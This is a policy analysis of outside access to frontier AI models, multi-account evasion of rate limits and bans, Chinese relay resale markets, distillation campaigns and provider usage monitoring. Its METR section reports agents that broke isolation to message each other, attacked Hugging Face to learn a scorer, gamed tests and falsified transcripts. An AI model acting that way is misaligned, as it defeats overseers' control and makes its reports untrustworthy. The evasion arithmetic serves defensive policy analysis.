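Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, concluded that control over access lets developers favour research that suits their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. Inflection, for example, picked bioengineering for outside testing because it considered that field high-risk. OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testers for GPT-4 were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain.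 Dangers that nobody at a company has thought of may go untested when the company chooses the fields and testers, though neither of these choices implies bad faith.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, argue that access to models needs its own field of study. They divide each access decision into three parts: which aspect of the model to share (such as its weights, training data or answers), what people may do with it (ask questions, inspect it, retrain it), and which group may do so. Access that is too loose can let a dangerous model spread with no way to recall it, while access that is too tight slows safety research and leaves a few organisations with most of the power over AI. They found little data on either risk, and noted that earlier research had mostly debated public release and neglected auditors and governments. They recommend testing each model under several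 kinds of access, because its abilities and its resistance to jailbreaks may differ between them.

### What each depth of access can show

| Depth of access | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API account | How does the product treat a normal customer? | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Higher limits or free credits | How often does a rare failure happen? | The same |
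| Fine-tuning (further training by the customer) | Can a customer train away the refusals? | What the unmodified model would do |
| Safeguards removed | What can the model do if its safeguards fail? | How hard the safeguards are to defeat |
| Internal logs and reasoning | What did the model do inside the company, and what reasons did it give? | How it would act in other situations |

Someone studying how a product treats the public should use the public version, even when deeper access is available, because a company could supply a slightly different model through a research channel. Developers can also quickly change the filters around their models, so two researchers who ask the same question a week apart may be testing different products. Harrington and Vermeulen therefore want developers to keep stable, labelled versions of the filters as well as the models.

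Some research needs more access than the table lists. To study how a model computes its answers, researchers have to inspect its weights and internal signals, and sometimes change them. The developers in the 2024 study didn't offer this access.

### Programmes in 2024 and agreements since

Harrington and Vermeulen studied six developers. Four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection) let researchers apply for subsidised API use. Applicants described themselves and their project. Anthropic reviewed applications about every four weeks, and OpenAI about every four to six. OpenAI also gave $1.25 million in credits to a US government programme for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic gave credits to the same programme, but not for research on model safety. None of the six developers shared information about how people used their models.

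The British government sought deeper access, and in 2023 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta agreed to let its AI Safety Institute (AISI) test their advanced models before release. By April 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all released models without letting AISI test them first. Developers reportedly worried about setting a precedent for other countries, and wanted to know how AISI ran its tests and how long they would take. Google and Anthropic later allowed some testing.

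AISI still depends on companies' consent. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, so evidently many developers have cooperated. But in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

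Researchers outside government can take part in some of the 2026 schemes described earlier, but only for narrow purposes. Anthropic's bug bounty covered only Fable 5's classifiers, and its Cyber Verification Program is for security work, not for studying Claude.

### METR at OpenAI

OpenAI gave outside researchers much deeper access after an incident in July 2026. It had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

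METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from OpenAI's records. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the raw reasoning that it hides from customers, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

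Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read them. OpenAI's cyber classifiers and rate limits hindered this work. OpenAI switched off the classifiers, a step that METR describes as crucial. It also raised the rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute, as high as any it publishes for its paid tiers, to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. METR estimates that it used $400,000 in free credits, twice what a customer on the Grow tier can now spend in a month.

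These records gave METR evidence about the agents' motives. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to trick the scoring software. They had worked out how to calculate the flags, but wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it checked.

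Nobody with an ordinary account could have discovered this, because about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to sell, and they left their messages on OpenAI's own systems.

METR's conclusions depended on which records OpenAI supplied. For the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the message board and added a set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. METR substantially revised its account as it got more data. It could test whether the final set was complete only because it also had messages from the board, which should match the transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each one, and concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for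 well over 95% of activity on the board.

OpenAI also controlled much of what METR could ask and publish. It chose the dates under investigation and could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report contained more than 100. The agreed questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and how training had produced the behaviour. METR couldn't run new tests on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

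METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the redactions marked in the text. It also admits that, while drafting and editing, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its findings, but an investigator with legal powers wouldn't face the same pressure. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, doesn't need an airline's consent to investigate a plane crash or publish its findings.

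### AISI and models without safeguards

AISI needed a different kind of access for its tests on Zero Energy, the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into at a median cost of $168. To learn whether a model could find its own way into a company network whose security design experts had reviewed, AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

A researcher using an ordinary account can't tell from a failed attack whether the model lacked the ability or refused. In the OpenAI test described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of the advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses less, completed nearly all of them. Someone who tested only Sol would badly underestimate what OpenAI's models of that generation could do. AISI tested with the safeguards off, so it could be more confident that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy because it lacked the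 ability, and that the Astra models' success was a real advance.

To find out whether OpenAI's safeguards would have stopped the attack, AISI would have to attack the model as OpenAI sells it, without losing its account for doing so. The test also can't show how OpenAI compares with its competitors. AISI expects to test other companies' frontier models in future, but those companies would have to agree.

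### How ordinary controls obstruct testing

Most outside researchers have neither an invitation like METR's nor official standing like AISI's, and many use commercial accounts. Rate limits and prices affect them more than they affect many attackers, because an attacker can stop after one success, while a researcher has to make repeated attempts to measure how often attacks succeed.

A researcher may want to know whether a model answers any of 500 harmful questions as often as once in 1,000 tries. To have a 95% chance of seeing such an answer, they would have to ask each question about 3,000 times, or 1.5 million times in total. If each response used 2,000 output tokens, this would cost $120,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's standard price, excluding input. On Anthropic's Start tier, the work would take three weeks under the output limit alone and 20 years under the $500 monthly spending limit.

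The account probably wouldn't last that long. If each harmful question had a 0.1% chance of triggering a ban, the researcher would have a 95% chance of losing the account before finishing the first of the 500. A provider's monitoring can't easily distinguish a researcher trying to get forbidden answers from a criminal doing the same.

AI companies have suspended accounts used for public-interest research, although suspensions seemed to be uncommon in 2024. Harrington and Vermeulen cite a study by Longpre and colleagues, who found such suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund after researchers tested whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted material. Identity checks have since made it harder for a banned researcher to open a new account.

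Companies can choose to relax these controls. For a public testing event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models with high rate limits and no bans for inappropriate prompts. To prevent abuse, the event used secure laptops and had a procedure for disclosing flaws.

Researchers also worry about being sued. Companies' terms prohibit much of the content that a safety test tries to produce. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue people who do. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to use a system don't break this law merely by using it for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen think that getting a harmful answer through a valid account is therefore arguably just a breach of the terms, but that the law is unclear enough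 to deter research. The US Department of Justice has said it won't prosecute good-faith security research, but this doesn't prevent companies from suing.

### Safe harbours and independent gatekeepers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly offered one for good-faith security research, which looks for weaknesses in a company's systems. Harrington and Vermeulen found it unclear whether any of the six developers protected safety research, such as trying to get a model to produce dangerous instructions.

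Longpre and colleagues proposed protecting researchers from account closures as well as lawsuits. Under one version, researchers would register their identity and research plan in advance. If the provider's monitoring flagged an account, a reviewer could compare the flagged requests with the plan and restore access if they matched. An attacker could also register a plausible plan, so the provider would still need to check who was applying. But if it accepted only people at universities and research institutes, it would exclude groups that combine research with advocacy, which are often the ones studying social harms.

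Developers have good reasons to be careful with deeper access. Kembery and colleagues warn that releasing a model's internal reasoning could make it easier to jailbreak. The reasoning could also help a competitor distill the model, and OpenAI cited its intellectual property when it limited what METR could quote. These risks justify vetting researchers and restricting what they take away, but they don't justify letting the company choose the research questions.

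The non-profit OpenMined has proposed a technical method that would let outside researchers test a model while the developer keeps the weights and logs private. Researchers would write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer would run the tests on the real ones and return the results. Researchers would still need some way to confirm that the developer had used the real model.

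Other proposals would change who decides which researchers get access. Liang and colleagues suggested a review board that would assess research proposals and recommend some to developers, who could still refuse. Harrington and Vermeulen would go further and let an independent body select researchers, distribute credits and authorise deeper access. They suggest building it into an existing institution, such as AISI or the US National Science Foundation. They also think the law may have to require access, because developers had been reluctant to work with AISI. Their model is the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a large online platform can refuse a vetted researcher's request only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

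This is the stronger proposal because a board that could only make recommendations would have had no power to widen METR's questions, and AISI's experience shows that even a government body can't count on access while companies can refuse it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, provides for some outside access. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories commit to giving independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market, to their reasoning where available, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the Code's rules on matters such as user data and disclosure. They generally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business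 days. A company can avoid the access commitment if it shows that its model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed. Otherwise it must give access to an "adequate" number of evaluators, whom it selects itself.

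## Many accounts and unauthorised resale

Rate limits, spending ceilings and bans apply to accounts, so one person can evade them by using several accounts, much as a depositor can split a large sum to stay under a bank's reporting threshold. A researcher who loses an account for asking forbidden questions will usually stop and appeal, but someone with less respect for the rules can carry on from another account.

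### The Sybil problem

Computer scientists call this the Sybil problem. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur distinguished entities, such as people or computers, from identities, the names under which they appear to others. He asked how a system that knows strangers only by their identities could tell whether two identities belong to the same entity. If no central authority vouches for the strangers, they have to prove they are separate by doing something a single entity couldn't, such as solving two hard puzzles at once.

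A test of resources has to be easy enough for the honest participant with the fewest resources to pass, so an attacker with 1,000 times as much can pass it for 1,000 identities at once. Unless everyone takes the test simultaneously, the attacker can also reuse the same resources for any number of identities, one after another. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't solve this, because a large enough group of false identities can vouch for more. Douceur concluded that a large system can't prevent false identities in practice unless a trusted authority ties each identity to one entity.

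An AI provider can act as that authority for its own service, but it doesn't know its customers personally, so it relies on identities issued by email companies, phone networks, card issuers and governments. Its assurance is only as good as those identities. Email addresses cost almost nothing, but government IDs are much harder to get in quantity, so OpenAI's rule of one verified account or organisation per person comes closest to Douceur's remedy.

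Payment thresholds do much worse at stopping one person from opening many accounts. A $5 threshold that a student can afford also lets someone with $5,000 open 1,000 accounts. In *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, Gupta, Saia and Young discuss a defence called resource burning, which makes each identity use up something of value, such as computation. Buying credit doesn't burn resources in this sense, because the buyer can still spend the credit on the service.

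### What many accounts add up to

Under Anthropic's old scheme, 80 Tier 1 accounts could together send 4,000 requests a minute, as many as one Tier 4 account. Opening the 80 accounts took $400 in credit purchases, at $5 each, which was the same amount Tier 4 required.

On the current tiers, the number of accounts needed depends on which limit matters. The table uses Anthropic's limits for Claude Fable 5.2.

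| Limit | One Start account | One Scale account | Start accounts needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 4,000 | 13,000 | 4 |
| Output tokens per minute | 100,000 | 800,000 | 8 |
| Monthly spending | $500 | $200,000 | 400 |

The spending ceiling is therefore the hardest limit to get around by adding accounts, but it can be done. A project as expensive as Anthropic's $100,000 attack on HAWK would take almost 17 years on one Start account and a month on 200, with the same inference cost either way.

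Extra accounts also weaken bans. In the earlier single-account example, the attacker had about a 9% chance of succeeding before a ban. If the attacker uses ten new accounts in turn, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.91^10, or about 61%. With 25 accounts it is about 91%. Doubling the detection rate cuts the ten-account figure to about 39%, but ten more accounts would raise it back above 60%.

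Linking accounts reduces an attacker's chance of eventual success more than detection does. Suppose each ban has a probability L of letting the provider find everything else the attacker controls and keep the attacker out for good. If s is the chance of success on one account, an attacker with unlimited accounts eventually succeeds with probability s/(s + L − sL). When L is zero, success is certain. When s is 9%, the chance falls to about 50% if L is 10%, and to about 17% if L is 50%.

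### The distillation campaigns

The largest documented cases of many accounts working together involve distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the developers got access through resale services. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

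Anthropic attributed the campaigns by comparing IP addresses, request metadata and server details. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through request metadata. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

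This is good evidence that the accounts were coordinated, because Anthropic could see all their requests. Outsiders have less evidence about who controlled them, because Anthropic described its records without publishing them. Anthropic also can't see directly what a developer did with Claude's answers.

Anthropic made further accusations in September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a news report carried by the US broadcaster WDEZ, Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and attributed the largest campaign to Alibaba. 안 (2026), who discloses that he is MiniMax's marketing partner in South Korea, gives more detail on Moonshot in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a column for ZDNet Korea. The table shows exchanges per account, calculated from Anthropic's counts.

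| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | About 24,000 | More than 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba, May to July | More than 3,500 | More than 151 million | About 43,000 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | About 300,000 | About 56 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of less than one a minute per account. The Moonshot accounts averaged fewer than six a day. Some accounts were surely much busier than average, but a per-minute limit strict enough to stop these campaigns would also have stopped most ordinary customers.

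안 reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude. Someone who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi might have been reading Claude's answer. Real customer questions are harder to tell apart from ordinary use than invented ones. The forwarded questions also contained sensitive material, including footage from hundreds of security cameras in Chengdu and data from a local police system.

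### How the accused side answers

The public reply has come mostly from the Chinese government rather than the companies. On 8 September, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) issued a warning naming six Chinese developers. According to 안, China's commerce ministry answered the next day that companies worldwide, including American ones, use distillation, and that China would respond firmly if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

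The ministry is right about the technique. Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* notes that the agencies said much the same. Fortune asked where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which favours sanctions, acknowledges that American developers face a charge of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet. These are serious responses to the complaint about copying, but they don't explain why anyone needed thousands of false accounts.

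The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these developers and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and it presented the campaigns as another reason for the restrictions. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly promoted the investigation behind the US warning, so the warning isn't fully independent support. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, a claim that is much harder to establish than the existence of the accounts. Just Security's article acknowledges that outsiders can't easily measure how much any one campaign improved a model.

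China's internet regulator seems to have taken the September allegations seriously. 안, citing the US technology publication The Information, reports that officials questioned all seven companies and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, but had not decided on any penalty. The regulator may have acted because Chinese police data had gone to an American company's servers, which would concern it whatever it thought of distillation.

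### A market for ordinary users

AI developers are only some of the customers for resold access. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens*, describes a market that also serves students, professors, engineers and hobbyists in China. These users send requests to a server abroad, known as a relay or "transfer station", which forwards them to the provider through one of its own accounts. Unlike a legitimate router, a relay has no agreement with the provider.

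Qian found that most businesses in this market do only one or two jobs, supplying accounts, running relays or reselling access in small amounts. If a provider shuts down a relay, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can be running within hours. Her account draws partly on informal conversations, so it is better evidence of how the market works than of its size.

The best measurement of the number of relays comes from the security company Team Cymru, which scanned the internet for them. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in an eight-day period (often rounded to 10,800), and that its count had grown to more than 80,000 by late September. The details that Team Cymru published, such as its finding that the relays were spread over 457 networks and that no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, refer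 to the initial 10,867.

Both totals count servers, not resellers, accounts or users. One business may run many relays, and Qian notes that some developers have built their own to avoid trusting a stranger with their data. Team Cymru could measure the traffic but couldn't read it. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to one group of 304 relays in eight days. Seventeen relays sent data straight to Anthropic, 58 times as much as they received. Markovic writes that this could fit large-scale automated querying, but coding tools also send long files and get short answers, so the ratio is weak evidence of distillation.

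Estimates of the number of resellers are much weaker. The summary of The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one person who works there, six of about 30 tenants sell access to American models. For the whole country, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) gives tens of thousands of resellers, while 안, retelling the same reporting, gives thousands to tens of thousands. The wider range is safer because nobody has a register of resellers to count from.

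### Why the price is so low

Qian found prices 70% to 90% below official prices. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relays and found even steeper discounts. The cheapest had a median discount of 97.8%, and the tenth cheapest 94.1%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. Lenhard works on preventing this kind of fraud and drew partly on a forum where sellers talk. Advertised prices also don't show how much anyone sold.

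Resellers can charge so little partly because they don't pay full price themselves. Some of their supply comes from promotional credits, shared subscriptions and other people's unused quotas, and some is bought with stolen cards. Nobody has established how much comes from each source.

Some customers also get a weaker model than the one they paid for, so a 90% discount may not be a real discount. Qian cites researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, who audited 17 relays. Access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for Google's own API.

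The relay can also keep every question and answer, and these records are valuable for training other models. In May, Qian could not verify that relays sold them systematically. In September, according to 안, Anthropic accused the Chinese company SenseTime of buying records of Claude conversations that a relay had stored. If the accusation is true, some resellers can sell access at a loss and recover the loss by selling their customers' data.

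Some resold access comes from genuine accounts. Lenhard (2026), in *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, describes brokers who buy unused credits from start-ups and resell them. One founder received an offer of access at 40% to 50% below list price, and a broker told Lenhard that a single account could spend $100,000 a day. An identity check can't prevent this, because a real company passed the check and someone else is using its account.

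Thieves use real customers' accounts too. Anthropic's September report describes an attacker who stole an API key from one victim and used it for about three weeks in attacks on others. The key's owner is the person most likely to notice this kind of misuse, if the provider sends an alert when usage changes suddenly.

### When evasion pays

Evasion is profitable as long as the value of access exceeds the cost of accounts plus the losses from bans. Suppose an account costs c dollars, and a ban also destroys b dollars of remaining credit. If each request has a probability d of triggering a ban, the account lasts 1/d requests on average. If each request is worth v dollars to the user after paying for inference, evasion is profitable when v/d > c + b, or equivalently when v > d(c + b).

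Two moderate controls can together stop a user whom neither would stop alone, because the expected cost of a ban is its probability multiplied by what the user would lose. For example, an account might cost $15, have $5 of credit left when it is banned, and face a 0.1% risk of a ban with each request. Evasion then adds 2 cents to the cost of each request, so a user who values each request at 10 cents will carry on. Raising the price of an account fivefold, to $75, increases the added cost to 8 cents, which is still not enough to stop this user. Doubling the detection rate as well brings the added cost to 16 cents, and the user stops.

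| Control | What it raises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, one account per person | Cost of an account | Verified customers can resell their access |
| Fees and waiting periods | Cost of an account, in money or time | Honest new customers bear it too |
| Better detection | Chance of a ban with each request | More false alarms if the provider is careless |
| Linking accounts | Number of accounts lost with each ban | Unrelated people may share a network or a card |
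| Sharing information between companies | Cost of moving to another provider | Privacy and competition law |
| Legal penalties for resellers | Losses beyond the account itself | Many operators are abroad |

Identity checks raise the cost of an account less than one might hope, because people also sell verified identities. Qian points to the black market around Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by scanning their eyes, where scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30 each. People whose identities are sold can also face legal trouble for what others do in their names.

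This cost matters to a student who wants cheap help with code, but hardly matters to a criminal who expects to make $100,000 from an attack. Higher costs will shrink the resale market long before they deter a determined attacker. A smaller market may still hinder attackers by leaving them with fewer suppliers. Qian observes that someone planning a biological attack could plausibly reach a model by the same means as a developer in a blocked country.

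Linking related accounts is probably the most useful control on the list for providers to improve. The operator of a large network hardly notices losing one $20 account, but loses $400,000 if that ban leads the provider to close 20,000 of them. Anthropic has built tools to detect coordinated activity across accounts, and the clues that exposed the DeepSeek campaign, such as shared payment methods, could not be seen by looking at any single account. A provider should still check what linked accounts did before closing them all, because students in one dormitory share a network and a relay's traffic may include thousands of harmless requests.

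A company can link accounts only through its own records, so it may not stop a user it has cut off from moving to another provider. According to The Information, the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code in April, around the time Anthropic introduced ID checks, though he didn't know whether the checks were the cause. He switched that weekend to Codex from OpenAI, which also bars customers in China, so Anthropic's enforcement had moved him to a competitor rather than stopping him.

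Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and Team Cymru gave affected providers the addresses of the relays it found. A shared list of addresses goes out of date as relays move. Lists of banned customers would stay useful for longer, but sharing them would spread personal data and repeat one company's mistakes at every other company. Egan and Heim suggested that companies that rent out chips use methods that reveal only the names two lists have in common. Those methods could reduce the privacy problem, but they wouldn't correct a mistaken ban.

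Payments are another place to look for links. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that 40 of the 100 relay services it surveyed accepted cryptocurrency, alongside ordinary Chinese payment apps. Payments from wallets that Chainalysis suspects are Chinese rose in the days after new American models came out, though the company, which sells tools for tracing such payments, can't confirm why. Tracing cryptocurrency would also miss much of the market, since the other 60 services didn't accept it.

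Just Security's article argues that technical defences leave the expected cost of a distillation campaign near zero, and that governments should sanction the developers and the relay operators that serve them. That estimate is fair for a large AI developer, which can treat a few thousand lost accounts as an ordinary expense, but too low for a small reseller, who loses accounts and credit with each ban. Sanctions would add a cost that doesn't depend on detecting each account, but governments would need enough evidence to name the right company.

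The value of access can also fall without any action by a provider. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at $7.50 per million output tokens from the most reputable relays, compared with $4.20 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that people can use openly. As such models improve, fewer ordinary users will have a reason to pay a reseller, but an attacker who needs an ability that only the strongest American models have will still have one.

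## What usage records can show

A provider can link accounts only through records it has kept. Anthropic traced the distillation campaigns through IP addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests. A government that wanted to supervise AI use would probably start with the same kinds of records. Usage records cover quantity (tokens, cost and timing), identity (accounts, keys and payment details) and content (prompts, answers and the results of automated checks).

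| Record | What a supervisor could infer | What a supervisor would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How much an account uses, on which models, and when its use changes | What the work is for |
| Identity | Which customer is responsible, and which accounts share a card or an address | Who is really using a stolen or resold account |
| Content | What someone asked for and received | Plans split between accounts or companies, and intentions nobody wrote down |

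### Quantity, identity and content

Records of how much an account uses are quite detailed. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all count hidden reasoning and cached text separately from other tokens. A supervisor could use these counts to tell an account that reasons at length about short questions from one that sends the same long document repeatedly, but not to tell whether the reasoning was about a legitimate task or a crime.

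A sudden change in usage is often better evidence of misuse than a high total. If a dental practice's API key normally sends 200 requests a day and then sends 20,000 overnight, someone may have stolen the key. The increase could also come from newly installed software, so the provider would have to ask the practice.

Identity records can include administrative events as well as names and card numbers. OpenAI logs changes to users, projects and API keys, for example, so an investigator could see that someone created a new key an hour before suspicious traffic began. According to Ansari, location records show which region handled a request but don't prove which machine ran it.

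When someone misuses an AI system with stolen credentials, accurate account records can lead an investigator to the victim of the theft instead of the person responsible. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports Anthropic's statement that some misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that this was hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

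The content of requests comes closest to showing a user's purpose, but often only when someone reads several requests together. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A systems administrator might ask either question. Asking both may suggest an attack, though a penetration tester would also have reason to do so.

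### Whether misuse would stand out

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that misuse has a recognisable pattern of computation. Such a pattern would help detect misuse without reading content, which is intrusive. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, study "non-model gains", which are improvements in what an AI system can do that don't come from improving the underlying model. Users can get these gains by using more computation on each problem, building better software around the model, or giving it special assets such as classified data. A developer can't anticipate all of these gains in tests before release, so the paper considers what cloud companies could notice afterwards.

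Monitoring computation could, in principle, work for tasks that attract misuse and benefit from a lot of inference, such as searching code for vulnerabilities. Even for that task, Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether the amount of inference is unusual enough for a cloud company to notice, or whether it will stay that way.

The earlier figures for AISI's simulated company network support their doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack lasted 15 hours and cost about 18 cents a minute. The contract app, running at its output limit on Anthropic's lowest standard tier, would spend $5.60 a minute, about 30 times as much. An alert for heavy spending would flag the contract app long before the attacker.

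Goemans and colleagues see more promise in combining signals. If a classifier finds possibly dangerous content and the same account's compute use jumps, the provider might be justified in inspecting selected logs, unless the activity fits a verified user's legitimate work.

Checking which accounts trigger two separate alerts can reduce the share of flagged accounts that are honest. Take a hypothetical provider with 100,000 accounts, 100 of which are misusing its model. An alert for unusual computation catches 80 of them but also flags 5% of the honest accounts, so only 1.6% of the accounts it flags are misusing the model. A content classifier used alone also catches 80 but flags only 1% of honest accounts, which makes the share 7%. If the two make independent errors, about 114 accounts trigger both, and 64 of those (56%) are misusing the model.

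The provider then has far fewer accounts to investigate, but it misses 36 of the 100 instead of 20. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because honest security researchers both run heavy workloads and ask alarming questions.

### Why a fixed token threshold drifts

A regulator could avoid judging usage patterns by requiring providers to examine any customer who uses more than a fixed number of tokens. But the number of tokens needed for a given task keeps changing.

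Ansari estimates that the training computation needed for a given capability falls by roughly a factor of three a year on the most demanding benchmarks, and says that the cost of inference is falling even faster. If the tokens needed for an attack fell by a factor of f each year, an attack that now needs N tokens would drop below a threshold of T tokens after ln(N/T)/ln(f) years. If f were 3, an attack that now needs ten times the threshold would drop below it in a little over two years.

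Legitimate use is growing towards the threshold, and the rule would catch more ordinary customers and fewer attackers each year. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* cites research by Signal65 that AI agents use up to 15 times as many tokens as chatbots. At 15 times the tokens, a business that used a tenth of its allowance for a chatbot would exceed the threshold by 50% after switching to agents.

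A fixed dollar threshold would also become outdated as models change. The median attack on AISI's network cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so an alert set at $300 would have caught the median attack with the older model but missed it with the newer one.

Models also differ in what they can do with the same number of tokens. Goemans and colleagues cite results in which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. A regulator could set a threshold for each model and revise it often, but would need new test results for each revision.

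### How long providers keep content

Investigators can use content only while it is stored. The table gives the companies' default rules for how long they keep it. The Google figures come from Ansari, who recorded them in May 2026.

| Service | What the company keeps | For how long | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can exclude their content |
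| Anthropic's strongest models | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for eligible customers |
| Google Cloud, standard rules | Prompts, for investigating suspected abuse | 90 days | Customers can opt out, and those with a master agreement are exempt |
| Google Cloud, designated advanced models | Prompts and answers | 60 days | The model developer's own retention policy doesn't shorten this |

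Anthropic keeps content for longer if it is part of a safety investigation.

OpenAI has two arrangements for customers that don't want it to keep their content. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves prompts and answers out of the abuse logs but lets customers use features that store data for them. Zero Data Retention also leaves prompts and answers out of the logs, and it turns off stored responses. Under both, OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review them. Some features, such as the batch queue, aren't eligible for zero retention, so customers with Zero Data Retention may still leave data behind when they use them.

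Zero retention mostly removes evidence of what customers used the model for. Bills and token counts remain, and OpenAI says its administrative logs don't change. But if investigators learn in June how an attacker disguised requests in May, they can't search May's prompts for others who used the same method. In 2025, Microsoft had a similar gap on its Azure cloud, where staff did not review suspected abuse by customers approved for modified monitoring.

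OpenAI can withdraw these arrangements from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. But it gives the customer written notice first, which would also warn a customer who was misusing the models.

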